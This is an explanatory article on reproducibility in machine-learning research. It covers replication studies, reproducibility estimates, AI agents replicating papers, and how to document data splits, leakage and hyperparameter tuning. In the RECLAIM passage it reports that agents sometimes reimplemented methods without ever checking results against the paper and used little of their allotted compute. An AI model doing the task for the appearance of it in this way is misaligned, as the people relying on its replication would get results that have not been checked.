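During these attempts, the team found 20 types of problem and encountered them 69 times in total. The last column below shows how many of the affected papers they failed to reproduce even partly. Since they failed with 11 of the 22 papers, a harmless problem should appear about equally often in the papers they reproduced and those they did not.

| Source | Problem | Papers affected | Not reproduced |
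|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Method code shared without experiment code | 5 | 1 |
| Code | Method code incomplete | 1 | 0 |
| Code | Code poorly documented | 1 | 0 |
| Code | Experiment setup missing or different from the paper | 2 | 0 |
| Code | Version of the code unclear | 3 | 0 |
| Code | Code shared only in compiled form | 2 | 2 |
| Code | Seeds and random-number generators not given | 4 | 0 |
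| Paper | Method described ambiguously | 5 | 3 |
| Paper | Experiment described ambiguously | 7 | 5 |
| Paper | Implementation described ambiguously | 12 | 7 |
| Paper | Several options named for a step, but not the one used | 2 | 1 |
| Paper | Hyperparameters online differ from those used | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | Hyperparameters not shared | 6 | 2 |
| Paper | Error in the paper | 1 | 0 |
| Data | Dataset found online differs from the one specified | 5 | 5 |
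| Data | Unspecified subset of a dataset used | 1 | 1 |
| Data | Preprocessed or augmented data not shared | 4 | 3 |
| Data | Split not described | 4 | 4 |
| Results | Results hard to compare with | 2 | 1 |
| Resources | Necessary hardware or software unavailable | 1 | 1 |

The data problems stand out because the team reproduced none of the papers that had them. In five papers, the dataset that the team found online did not match the one in the paper, and four papers did not describe the split. Either problem can leave the second team testing the model on different data, as with the two versions of D in the tweet example. A dataset's owners may change it after the paper appears, so a mismatch is not always the authors' fault. But if the authors had recorded the version, the second team would at least know that it had the wrong one.

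Gundersen and colleagues conclude that documenting the data is extremely important and that how well the code is documented matters much less, as long as the authors share it. The numbers are too small to support such a clear ranking. If a problem had no effect on replication and occurred in five of the 22 papers, the chance that all five would be among the 11 failures would be just under 2%, and for four papers it would be about 4.5%. With 20 types of problem to check, a pattern that strong can easily appear by chance.

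One equally strong pattern links an omission to success. The team reproduced all four papers that did not give their seeds. This is probably because the team could notice missing seeds, or an unclear code version, only when there was code to inspect, and they reproduced nearly all the papers that came with code. The finding about code documentation has the same weakness. Only one of the seven papers with code failed to replicate, so hardly any fault in the code could have been linked to failure.

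The effect of the data problems may also be hard to separate from the effect of missing code. Ten of the 11 failures are papers without usable code, and code often shows how the authors split their data. Leaving the split out of the paper can therefore stop a replication when the code is missing, but may not matter when the second team has it.

The team also fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, to the 22 papers, using all 20 problem types as features. It classified 91% of the papers correctly and gave the largest weights to mismatched datasets, missing seeds and undescribed splits, in that order. But the team tested the model on the same papers they had fitted it to. With 20 weights for 22 papers, a model can get most of the answers right even if the features are unrelated to the outcome, so the regression adds nothing to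 the raw counts.

The two projects got different results for hyperparameters. Raff found that specifying them was clearly related to successful replication. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced four of the six papers that did not share them and were surprised to find no link with failure. Raff's result deserves more weight for anyone who has only the paper to work from, because his study covered more than ten times as many papers and he never used the authors' code, which often contains the missing values.

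### From 22 attempts to an estimate for the whole field

These 22 attempts are the basis of the claim that the reproducibility of AI research rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Coakley and colleagues took the success rates of 86% and 33% and applied them to the papers in their survey. In 2024, 64% of empirical papers had both open code and open data, and 27% had open data only:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.550 + 0.089 ≈ 0.64

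For 2014, the shares are 11% and 57%, which gives 28%. The remaining papers, 32% in 2014 and 9% in 2024, used private data. Coakley and colleagues describe them as excluded from the estimate, but they stay in the denominator, which in effect counts them all as irreproducible. Removing them from the denominator changes the estimates to 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a smaller improvement.

The success rates are the weakest part of the calculation. The 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 97% for six out of seven, and about 15% to 58% for five out of 15. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula in small samples.) The table shows how much the result depends on the success rates and on other choices.

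| Assumption | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of 86% and 33%, as published | 28% | 64% |
| Same rates, papers with private data excluded | 42% | 70% |
| Full successes only (5 of 7 and 1 of 15) | 12% | 48% |
| Both rates at the lower end of their intervals | 14% | 35% |
| Both rates at the upper end | 44% | 78% |

The last two rows exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because both rates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. But the intervals account only for chance variation in a small sample, not for the fame of the papers, the 40-hour limit or the generous definition of success. The calculation also assumes that papers labelled "open code" in the survey have code as useful as the code the replication team had found and tried to use.

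The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Far more papers now share code, so the estimate has to rise as long as code helps and the two rates stay constant over time. Coakley and colleagues call their numbers approximations and the estimate highly uncertain. Extending the trend beyond 2024 would be risky, since Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences they studied.

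### AI agents that work from the paper

Two projects in which people spent months or years replicating papers have covered fewer than 300 papers. AI agents can attempt many more, but they depend on what is written down because they usually can't ask the authors. Their failures are also harder to interpret, since an agent may fail even when the paper is good.

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without using the authors' code. They worked with an author of each paper to break the replications down into a total of 8,316 small requirements, and a language model graded the agents on these. Each score is the weighted share of requirements met. The best agent at the time scored 21.0%, and doctoral researchers given 48 hours scored 41.4% on three of the papers. The conference had selected all 20 papers for special presentation,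 but the benchmark's creators still gave the agents an addendum to each one with clarifications from its authors.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, used the same benchmark to look for missing details. They had a language model compare 8,921 requirements from 23 papers with the text of each paper. It classified 45.4% of the requirements as fully specified, 50.2% as partly specified and 4.4% as not mentioned. Missing hyperparameters were the most common type of gap, at 26.2%, followed by vague descriptions, at 21.9%. In another 13.4%, the paper only referred the reader elsewhere.

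Data was the worst category here too, with papers fully specifying only 5.4% of the requirements for obtaining datasets. They fully specified 30.0% of the requirements for evaluation and metrics, often naming a metric without explaining how it was computed. The 5.4% probably overstates the problem, because the analysis counts missing download links and preprocessing scripts as omissions, and a person can usually find a famous dataset by its name. Liu and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because they propose a new format to replace the traditional paper. But they measured something different from the 2024 replication study and reached a similar conclusion about data.

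For *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), researchers manually compared the code for every task in the benchmark with the description in the corresponding paper. The papers often left out details such as the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. They contradicted the code much less often, so a reader is more likely to have to guess a detail than to be misled about it.

More recent agents score higher, but complete replications are still uncommon. The most direct evidence on machine-learning papers comes from *RECLAIM*, which tested whether agents could reproduce a result chosen in advance from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% for papers without a released trained model and 15% for those without released code. The test excluded Claude,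 GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents available would probably do better.

The fall from 41% to 15% is consistent with missing code being a serious obstacle, although the three groups contain different papers and those without code may be harder. It can't be the only obstacle, because even the best agent failed on most of the papers that had everything. The agents were often careless. In 63 of 400 runs, they wrote the method themselves and never checked any of it against the paper's numbers, and failed runs used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed. The authors were also partly to blame, because for seven papers the files released with the model gave a different setting from the one in the paper.

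Better judgement can make up for some missing details. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to replicate single figures from papers within an hour, with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 writing the code. On papers outside its training set, Faraday scored on average 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 wrote the code in both cases, so Faraday's gain over GPT-5.5 alone presumably came from better decisions about what to run. The GPT-5.5 judge that scored the work had also supplied the training signal, which may have favoured Faraday. However, human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge did.

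Tests in other sciences show the same gap between partial and full success. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark from UniPat AI, has 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. The agents receive the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the specialist software. The best of ten set-ups, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available points on average. It scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. For 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten set-ups achieved a full reproduction.

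The largest replication attempt so far was a public challenge. Hugging Face's guide for participating agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asked them to reproduce the major claims of papers from that year's conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) were fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a paper left out something essential.

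## Recording the data, the splits and the features

In the 2024 replication study, the team reproduced none of the papers with a mismatched dataset or an undescribed split. Authors can prevent most such problems by releasing a few files with the paper. The table below follows the pipeline from the raw data to the finished features.

| What to record | What a second team must guess without it | Record that removes the guess |
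|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Which release of the dataset the authors used | Archive link and file hash |
| Exclusions | Which examples they removed | Script, with the number of examples left after each rule |
| Cleaning | How they treated duplicates, outliers and missing values | Script and a hash of the cleaned file |
| Split | Which examples were in the test set | List of example identifiers for each set |
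| Feature building | Which steps they applied, in what order, with what settings | Script and its output, such as the vocabulary |
| Feature selection | Which features they kept | Script and a list of the features |
| Fitting | Whether any step used the test data | Code that shows where the split happens |

### From the source to a clean file

The name of a dataset doesn't identify its contents, and a web address may not last. In their 2022 review, Gundersen and colleagues cite an analysis that found a median lifespan of 9.3 years for 14,489 web pages named in paper abstracts. An archive that keeps every version under a permanent identifier is safer.

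A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, so a team repeating the tweet study can check in seconds whether it has the same copy of D. But a hash can't restore a lost file, and a mismatch doesn't show whether a tweet is missing or the formatting has changed harmlessly, so authors should also give the number of examples with each label.

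Reporting how many examples each exclusion removed also helps other teams rebuild a dataset. Suppose D has 12,000 tweets, and the team drops 2,000 neutral ones and then 400 duplicates, which leaves 9,600. If a second team applies the same rules and drops 2,000 neutral tweets but only 250 duplicates, which leaves 9,750, it knows that it has defined "duplicate" differently. If the first team removed tweets by hand or kept a random sample, others can rebuild the dataset only from a list of tweet identifiers.

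Exclusions can also change what a score means. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study on predicting autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The invented team similarly dropped the neutral tweets, so its 91.3% applies only to tweets that someone has already judged positive or negative.

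### Which examples went where

According to the 2022 review, only 16% of the papers in the 2018 survey specified the validation set, and 30% specified the test set. Without the test set, a second team can't check the model's answers example by example.

Giving the seed of a random split is better than nothing, but the same seed will pick different tweets if the file is in another order or the library has changed how it shuffles. A list of identifiers avoids both problems. The identifiers should be permanent, because row numbers shift when someone deletes a tweet. For cross-validation, the list should show which part of the data, or fold, each example belongs to.

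The list should also show which examples come from the same recording or person. Researchers who study emotions with DEAP, a dataset of physiological recordings, often cut each recording into short segments. If they do this before splitting the data, segments of one recording can end up in both the training set and the test set. Tweets by the same person pose a similar risk, and a column with an anonymous number for each person would let readers check for it.

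Many datasets come with a standard split, which authors can record just by naming it. But a whole field may then choose methods that happen to suit one test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested this with part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018 and got six to run.

They reproduced the published ranking of the taggers on the standard split of the Penn Treebank, a collection of labelled newspaper text. They then made 20 random splits of the same size and counted how often each tagger was significantly more accurate than the one ranked just below it. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with newer labels.

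| Better tagger in the published ranking | Next one down | Penn Treebank (of 20) | OntoNotes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | TnT | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS | Collins | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford | LAPOS | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J | Stanford | 19 | 20 |
| Flair | NLP4J | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held up on the random splits, but Stanford's lead over LAPOS did not. On the standard split of the Penn Treebank, Stanford had scored significantly higher than LAPOS, at 97.35% against 97.22%. Gorman and Bedrick used a stricter significance threshold for the random splits because they ran 20 tests, which may explain part of the change. Stanford was less accurate than LAPOS in only two of the 20 random splits of the Penn Treebank, but in 14 of the 20 splits of OntoNotes.

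Gorman and Bedrick recommend random splits for comparing systems. A reply, *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), argues that random splits overestimate how well a system will do on new text. It recommends collecting more varied test data or, failing that, deliberately making the test set unlike the training set (an adversarial split). Gorman and Bedrick's own results partly support the argument about overestimation, since their taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits. They cite the word "asbestos", which occurs 15 times in a single training document of the standard split but only once in the test set. Shuffling sentences at random spreads such words across both sets.

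*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a study of speech recognition that favoured random splits over adversarial ones. It attributes the disagreement to experiments with too few languages, datasets, splits and models. The two kinds of split also measure different things, since repeated random splits test whether a ranking is stable on similar text and adversarial splits test how systems cope with unfamiliar text. Authors should report the standard split, so that others can compare their scores, and add random or adversarial splits, depending on their claim. The choice of split can change scores considerably. The 2022 review cites work on programs that analyse sentence structure, whose scores differed by 2% to 12% between standard and random splits.

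### Features and the order of the steps

Some pipeline steps learn from the data before the model does. For example, a program may compute an average to fill in missing values, or pick the features that best predict the label. This is called fitting the step, and it is safest to fit every step on the training data alone.

A well-known statistics textbook shows how selecting features before cross-validation can make the estimated error far too low. Its example has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 features of random noise, so the true error rate of any classifier is 50%. The analyst picks the 100 features that correlate best with the labels across all 50 samples, then uses cross-validation to estimate the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the label of the most similar training sample. Over 50 simulations, the estimated error averaged 3%.

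The correlation between a noise feature and the labels of 50 samples has a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the best 100 will have correlations of about 0.3 or more by chance. Each one is a weak predictor, but together they separate the two classes almost perfectly. The pattern also holds in the samples that cross-validation leaves out, because those samples helped to choose the features. The correct procedure is to set aside the left-out samples first and choose the features again in every fold. The estimated error is then near 50%, which is the correct value when the features are noise.

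Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* retell the example with 200 people, 1,000 genes and the best 20 genes, and also give an error of 3%, which looks too low for those settings. Each selected gene would separate the two groups by about 0.38 standard deviations, and all 20 together by 0.38 × √20 ≈ 1.7. Two bell curves that far apart overlap enough to give an error of about 20%. That estimate would still be badly wrong, but chance has less effect with a larger sample and fewer features.

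Suppose the analyst writes: "We selected the 100 features most correlated with the label and evaluated a nearest-neighbour classifier with five-fold cross-validation." This sentence fits both the wrong procedure and the right one, so a reader can't tell whether the error should be 3% or 50%. Adding "in each fold, using only the training samples" would remove the ambiguity. For example, *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for avoiding leakage, specifies "the top 100 genes per fold" in its ovarian cancer case study.

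Vague wording makes published work hard to audit. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) checked 101 papers that used the DEAP dataset, and had to infer the order of the steps from the text. Sixty-four papers did not reduce their features. Of the other 37, apparently only two passed the check on feature reduction. Some of the other 35 may have done the analysis correctly but described it badly.

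Experts disagree about whether steps that don't use the labels can be run on the whole dataset before splitting. The textbook allows an analyst to keep the 1,000 most variable features before the split, because this gives no feature an unfair advantage in predicting the label. The *bioLeak* case study similarly keeps the 2,000 most variable genes across all its samples. Kapoor and Narayanan are stricter and count filling in missing values on the whole dataset as leakage. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) calls the harmlessness of label-free steps only "a common intuition". Fitting these steps on the training data alone usually takes little extra work, and authors who don't do so should at least state which steps came before the split.

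Oversampling before the split is more clearly dangerous. When one class is rare, analysts often use SMOTE to create artificial examples that lie between real ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites work on a dataset about births in which applying SMOTE before the split put very similar examples in both the training and test sets and inflated the test accuracy. If a paper says only "we balanced the classes with SMOTE", readers can't tell whether this was done before or after the split.

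The code is the best record of the order of the steps. Libraries such as scikit-learn can bundle the steps so that the program refits all of them in every fold, and releasing the bundle documents the order it enforces.

### How common leakage is

By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had collected 22 reviews of published studies from 17 scientific fields that use machine learning. The reviews identified leakage in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types.

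| Type | Example | What a reader needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Authors test a model on its own training data | The split |
| Preprocessing on all the data | They fill in missing values before splitting | The order of the steps |
| Feature selection on all the data | The textbook example | The order of the steps |
| Duplicates | Copies of a tweet are in both sets | The treatment of duplicates |
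| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it | A list of features, with reasons |
| Temporal leakage | Some test data are older than the training data | The date of each example |
| Dependent samples | One patient's images are in both sets | A number for each patient |
| Sampling bias | Authors test in one region and make claims about others | The source and the exclusions |

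Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly. They include sampling bias because it also inflates scores, though they acknowledge that earlier work did not treat it as leakage.

By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers affected by leakage in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. The total rises whenever someone publishes another review, so its growth doesn't show that leakage had become more common. One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 648 papers.

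Twenty of the 41 reviews also give the number of papers they examined. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%). The rates ranged from 15% in one review of neuroimaging to 100% in two small reviews. Researchers tend to review fields where they suspect problems, so 55% is probably too high for science as a whole. The total of 648 is certainly too low, and *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that it is a vast underestimate, because systematic checks in many fields have found leakage in most of the studies they sampled.

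Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Of the 12 papers they found with complete code and data, four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older method. All four had leakage. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were no better in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, a metric on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Two of the four papers had wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values someone had already filled in, so the record of a dataset's source should include any processing already done to it.

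None of these errors was visible in the text of the papers, according to the Princeton page. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. Authors have to argue that the training and test data never mixed, that every feature is legitimate and that the test set matches the scientific claim. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheet would have caught the leakage in all four papers, but they already knew where the errors were when they tested it. An author who doesn't realise that a reused dataset is contaminated could answer honestly and still be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. They later helped to develop a broader checklist, REFORMS.

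### Datasheets and how fully people fill them in

Much of the information about a dataset is the same for everyone who uses it, so its creators can record it once. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet for this purpose. In it, the creators state why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it. The NeurIPS track for new datasets and benchmarks made datasheets a requirement, according to the 2022 review. Croissant, a newer format, stores similar information in fields that software can read.

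Dataset creators tend to leave out the details that another team needs most. *CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 dataset papers for 30 Croissant fields and found that the average paper documented 19.2 of them (64%). Over 99% gave basic facts such as the name and a description, and over 90% discussed uses and limitations. Fewer than 25% documented when the data were collected, what was missing or how the creators had filled the gaps. These papers were written to introduce datasets, so studies that only use a dataset are unlikely to describe it better.

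*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that 92% of datasets on the repositories it examined had a description of their examples, but only half had information on missing values. That share ranged from no datasets on one repository to all of them on another. Information was usually present when a repository had a field for it and almost never present otherwise. Adding a field to an upload form may therefore improve documentation more than asking authors to be thorough.

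Even a complete datasheet covers only the dataset as its creators released it, so authors who use the dataset must still document their own changes to it.

### Data that authors cannot share

Authors often can't publish medical records or other personal data. A second team can then run the original code on data of its own, but a lower score won't prove that the first result was wrong. The 2022 review cites evidence that models do worse even on new data collected from the same sources as the original. To interpret a difference, the second team needs to know how its data compare with the originals. The authors can usually share:

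- a data dictionary with the meaning, unit and permitted values of each variable
- the rules for including people, and the number left after each rule
- summary statistics for each split, without groups so small that they could identify someone
- the full code, with an artificial data file in the same format so that outsiders can run it
- results from the same code on a public dataset, if a suitable one exists

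Outsiders can use the artificial file to check the order of the steps and look for leakage in the code, but not to confirm the published score.

A published list of which patients are in each split can reveal patient numbers even if they are hashed, because anyone who knows the format can hash every possible number and look for matches. It is safer to give each patient a random identifier and have whoever holds the data keep the key that links identifiers to patients. Researchers who later get permission to use the records can then reconstruct the exact split.

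Sometimes authors can share only identifiers, not content. A second team can try to download tweets again from a list of their identifiers, but it won't get those that people have since deleted. If the paper reports the original counts for each label and split, the team can see how much is missing.

The holder of the data can also run other people's code on it and return only the scores. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a similar arrangement for science in general, in which an impartial third party keeps a secret test set. An outside team could then test its own reimplementation on confidential records without seeing them. Without such an arrangement, the paper should at least state who controls the data, who may apply for access and how long approval usually takes.

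## Recording hyperparameters and the search for them

Once a second team has the right tweets in the right splits, it can train M with the original learning rate if the paper reports it, and that may be enough to reproduce the score. But someone who wants to use M on other data will probably need a different learning rate, and so needs to know how to search for one. A reader who wants to judge whether M really beats its baseline also needs to know how much the original team tuned each one.

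The team with the tweet classifier could cover all this in a few lines.

| What to record | What the team could write |
|---|---|
| Final values | "Learning rate 0.003; the configuration file lists the rest" |
| Range searched | "Learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1" |
| Reason for the range | "We started from the library's default and went up and down" |
| Search method | "By hand, choosing each value after seeing the last result" |
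| Number of trials | "12, including two that crashed" |
| Selection criterion | "Highest validation accuracy at the end of training" |
| Results | A file with the settings and validation score of every trial |
| The same for the baseline | "One trial, with the published settings" |

The last row is the most awkward to fill in and the most useful to a sceptical reader. The file of results takes almost no extra work, since the team has to compute those scores anyway.

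### What papers report

At NeurIPS 2018, Joelle Pineau presented a survey of 50 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Of these papers, 90% gave all the hyperparameters for their own method and 60% gave all of them for the baselines, but only 20% explained how the values were chosen. These percentages are from *Improving Reproducible Deep Learning Workflows with DeepDIVA* (Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues, 2019), which copied them from a video of the talk.

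*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. Of these papers, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 14% named the search strategy, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

Both surveys are old, and the survey of 56,800 papers didn't count these items separately. A small recent count suggests that many baselines still get little tuning. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) examined one baseline from each of 20 benchmark papers. Seven were tuned with an explicit search, three were tuned on validation data, and ten used only fixed settings.

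Missing hyperparameters did not predict failed replication in the small 2024 study, perhaps because a second team can tune the model itself and reach a similar score. But that team can't tell from the score how much the original researchers tuned the baseline.

### How the best score grows with the number of trials

Suppose a team picks five hyperparameter settings at random, trains a model with each, and gets validation scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. The average, 0.774, is the score we should expect from a single random trial. A team that runs several trials and keeps the best will usually do better, and in 2019 Dodge and colleagues derived a formula to estimate by how much.

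The best of n trials is at most v only if all n trials score at most v. Since the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one trial ≤ v)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is this number minus the probability that the best score is below v. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the formula uses the scores the team already has. If there are B scores, sorted from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, then a share i/B of them are no higher than vᵢ. The expected best score after n trials is therefore

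E(n) = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all B scores. With five scores and n = 5, the top score of 0.90 gets a weight of 1 − (4/5)⁵ = 0.672, because five random draws from the list would miss it about a third of the time. The weights for 0.80, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70 are 0.250, 0.068, 0.010 and 0.0003. The weighted sum is 0.863.

Suppose M and its baseline are equally good and both have this spread of scores. If the team gives M five trials and the baseline one, M will lead by nine points on average (0.863 against 0.774) only because it was tuned more.

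*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had proposed reporting the expected best of n runs a year before the 2019 paper did. The 2019 paper uses n for both the number of trials and the number of scores, which could confuse anyone programming the formula. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) repeats the derivation because the original contains inaccuracies.

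Plotting E(n) against n shows which method is better at each budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on a set of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better with larger budgets. If a paper reported only the best scores, a reader who could run only five trials would not learn that logistic regression was the better choice.

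They also used the curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into published results. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, random search would need about 55 trials, or 18 days on a GPU, for its expected best score to match the published one. The BiDAF paper did not report its tuning method or budget.

The formula works only if the trials are independent, as they are in random search. It doesn't work for the tweet team's search by hand, in which each choice depended on the last result. A survey cited in Gundersen and colleagues' 2022 review put manual tuning at around 45% at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, so the formula can't be used for a lot of research. A search by hand is also the hardest kind to repeat, because another person would make different choices. The team can still report every value it tried, in order.

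### A dispute about the formula

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula's answer is too low on average whenever n is greater than 1. The formula in effect draws from the observed scores with replacement, so it can draw 0.75 twice and miss 0.90. The paper's unbiased alternative takes every possible group of n different scores and averages the best score from each group. The weight of vᵢ becomes C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

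For the five scores above, the two formulas give these results:

| Trials (n) | 2019 formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.852 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.863 | 0.900 |

With the unbiased formula, the gap between one trial and five is almost 13 points instead of nine. Tang and colleagues also give an example in which the older formula, averaged over many samples, ranks two text classifiers in the wrong order. Researchers often compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed scores many times. Tang and colleagues found that for n = 20, bootstrapped intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

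Dodge and his co-authors replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accept that the 2019 formula is biased but argue that the unbiased one varies more from sample to sample. In simulations, the 2019 formula had the lower average squared error. They also used 100 real trials each of a neural network and a simpler model, and the neural network was the better of the two. When they compared the models using samples of 15 to 30 of these trials, the unbiased formula led to the wrong choice more often than the 2019 formula did.

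That last test used all the trials in each sample (n = B), where the unbiased estimate is the best observed score, as the last row of the table shows. It therefore also tested the usual practice of comparing two best scores. The result suggests that this practice is less reliable than the biased formula, though the test covered only one pair of models.

The choice of formula matters most when n is close to B. With 100 trials, the curves from the reply look much the same under either formula. Authors can avoid most of the problem by running more trials than the largest budget they want to discuss, and by publishing all the scores so readers can apply either formula.

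*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) introduced the first confidence bands for these curves, but they became too wide to be useful after eight trials. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) assumes a particular shape for the scores near the best settings, so it can extrapolate beyond the 48 trials in its examples.

### Claimed gains that better tuning removed

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, an old type of network, with two newer types that had beaten it in published results. It used the same automatic tuner for all three. The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

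| Network | Earlier published score (parameters) | Score after tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS, designed by an automatic search | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

All three networks improved, but the LSTM improved by far the most, going from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which is hard to avoid when developing a new model. They can't rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. On a third dataset, where they trained for much less time than the highway network's inventors had, they did not beat the best published score.

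Their results also show why authors should state which dataset they tuned on. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on another collection of text, Wikitext-2. With settings tuned on Wikitext-2 itself, it scored 65.9.

This kind of comparison takes a lot of computation. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune one of their LSTMs. They estimate that a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter, would have needed nearly 8,000. That estimate is too low, since six hyperparameters with five values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

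Lucic, Kurach and colleagues did a similar study of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images, in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). They tested seven versions with 100 random settings each on four datasets. None was consistently better than the version from the original 2014 paper, and a worse GAN with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small one. They recommend reporting the distribution of the best score at a fixed budget instead of a single best score.

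Their results still show differences between GANs on individual datasets. On photographs of faces, the best version had an error score of 30.0 and the 2014 version 55.0. On handwritten digits, the version that did best on faces scored 20.3 and the 2014 version 6.8. A team could therefore make either one look better by choosing the dataset.

### Search ranges that change the conclusion

Even when every method gets the same number of trials, a comparison can be unfair because of the range of hyperparameter values searched. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this with optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They first repeated a well-known image classification experiment that tuned only the learning rate, and a simple optimiser, SGD, gave higher test accuracy than the more complex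 Adam. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's update rule that is usually left at its default, the difference disappeared.

The second search ended in a tie between Adam and SGD, which still contradicts the claim that SGD is better. Cooper and colleagues point out that a significance test doesn't protect against this. The test treats the search ranges as given, but the ranges produced the difference.

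They propose that researchers should log everything needed to repeat each search, including the code, seed, ranges, results and total running time. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that researchers should explain how they chose the settings of the search itself. In the SGD experiment, readers would have known what to try next if the paper had included a sentence such as "we left ε at its default".

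Writing "we used the default settings" is not enough, because defaults differ between libraries and some are poor. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) tested methods that are supposed to make tuning the learning rate unnecessary. With the defaults from their published code, none beat the study's conventional baseline on any task. Conventional optimisers did well on many of the tasks when their defaults were chosen from evidence.

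Authors can also use a small search to check whether a new method wins only because its baselines were poorly tuned. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models to reason, tried six learning rates on two of its baselines. The rate used in the main experiments was the best or joint best for both, and no other rate brought either baseline close to the new method. The check used only one seed and varied only the learning rate, so it rules out a poorly chosen learning rate as the explanation for the gap, but not other explanations. Most of the EMNLP papers offered less evidence than this.

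### Which data the team used to choose

Researchers should state which metric they used to select a model, which data they measured it on, and at what point in training. "We kept the best model" could mean the best on the validation set or the best on the test set, and selecting on the test set is a form of leakage.

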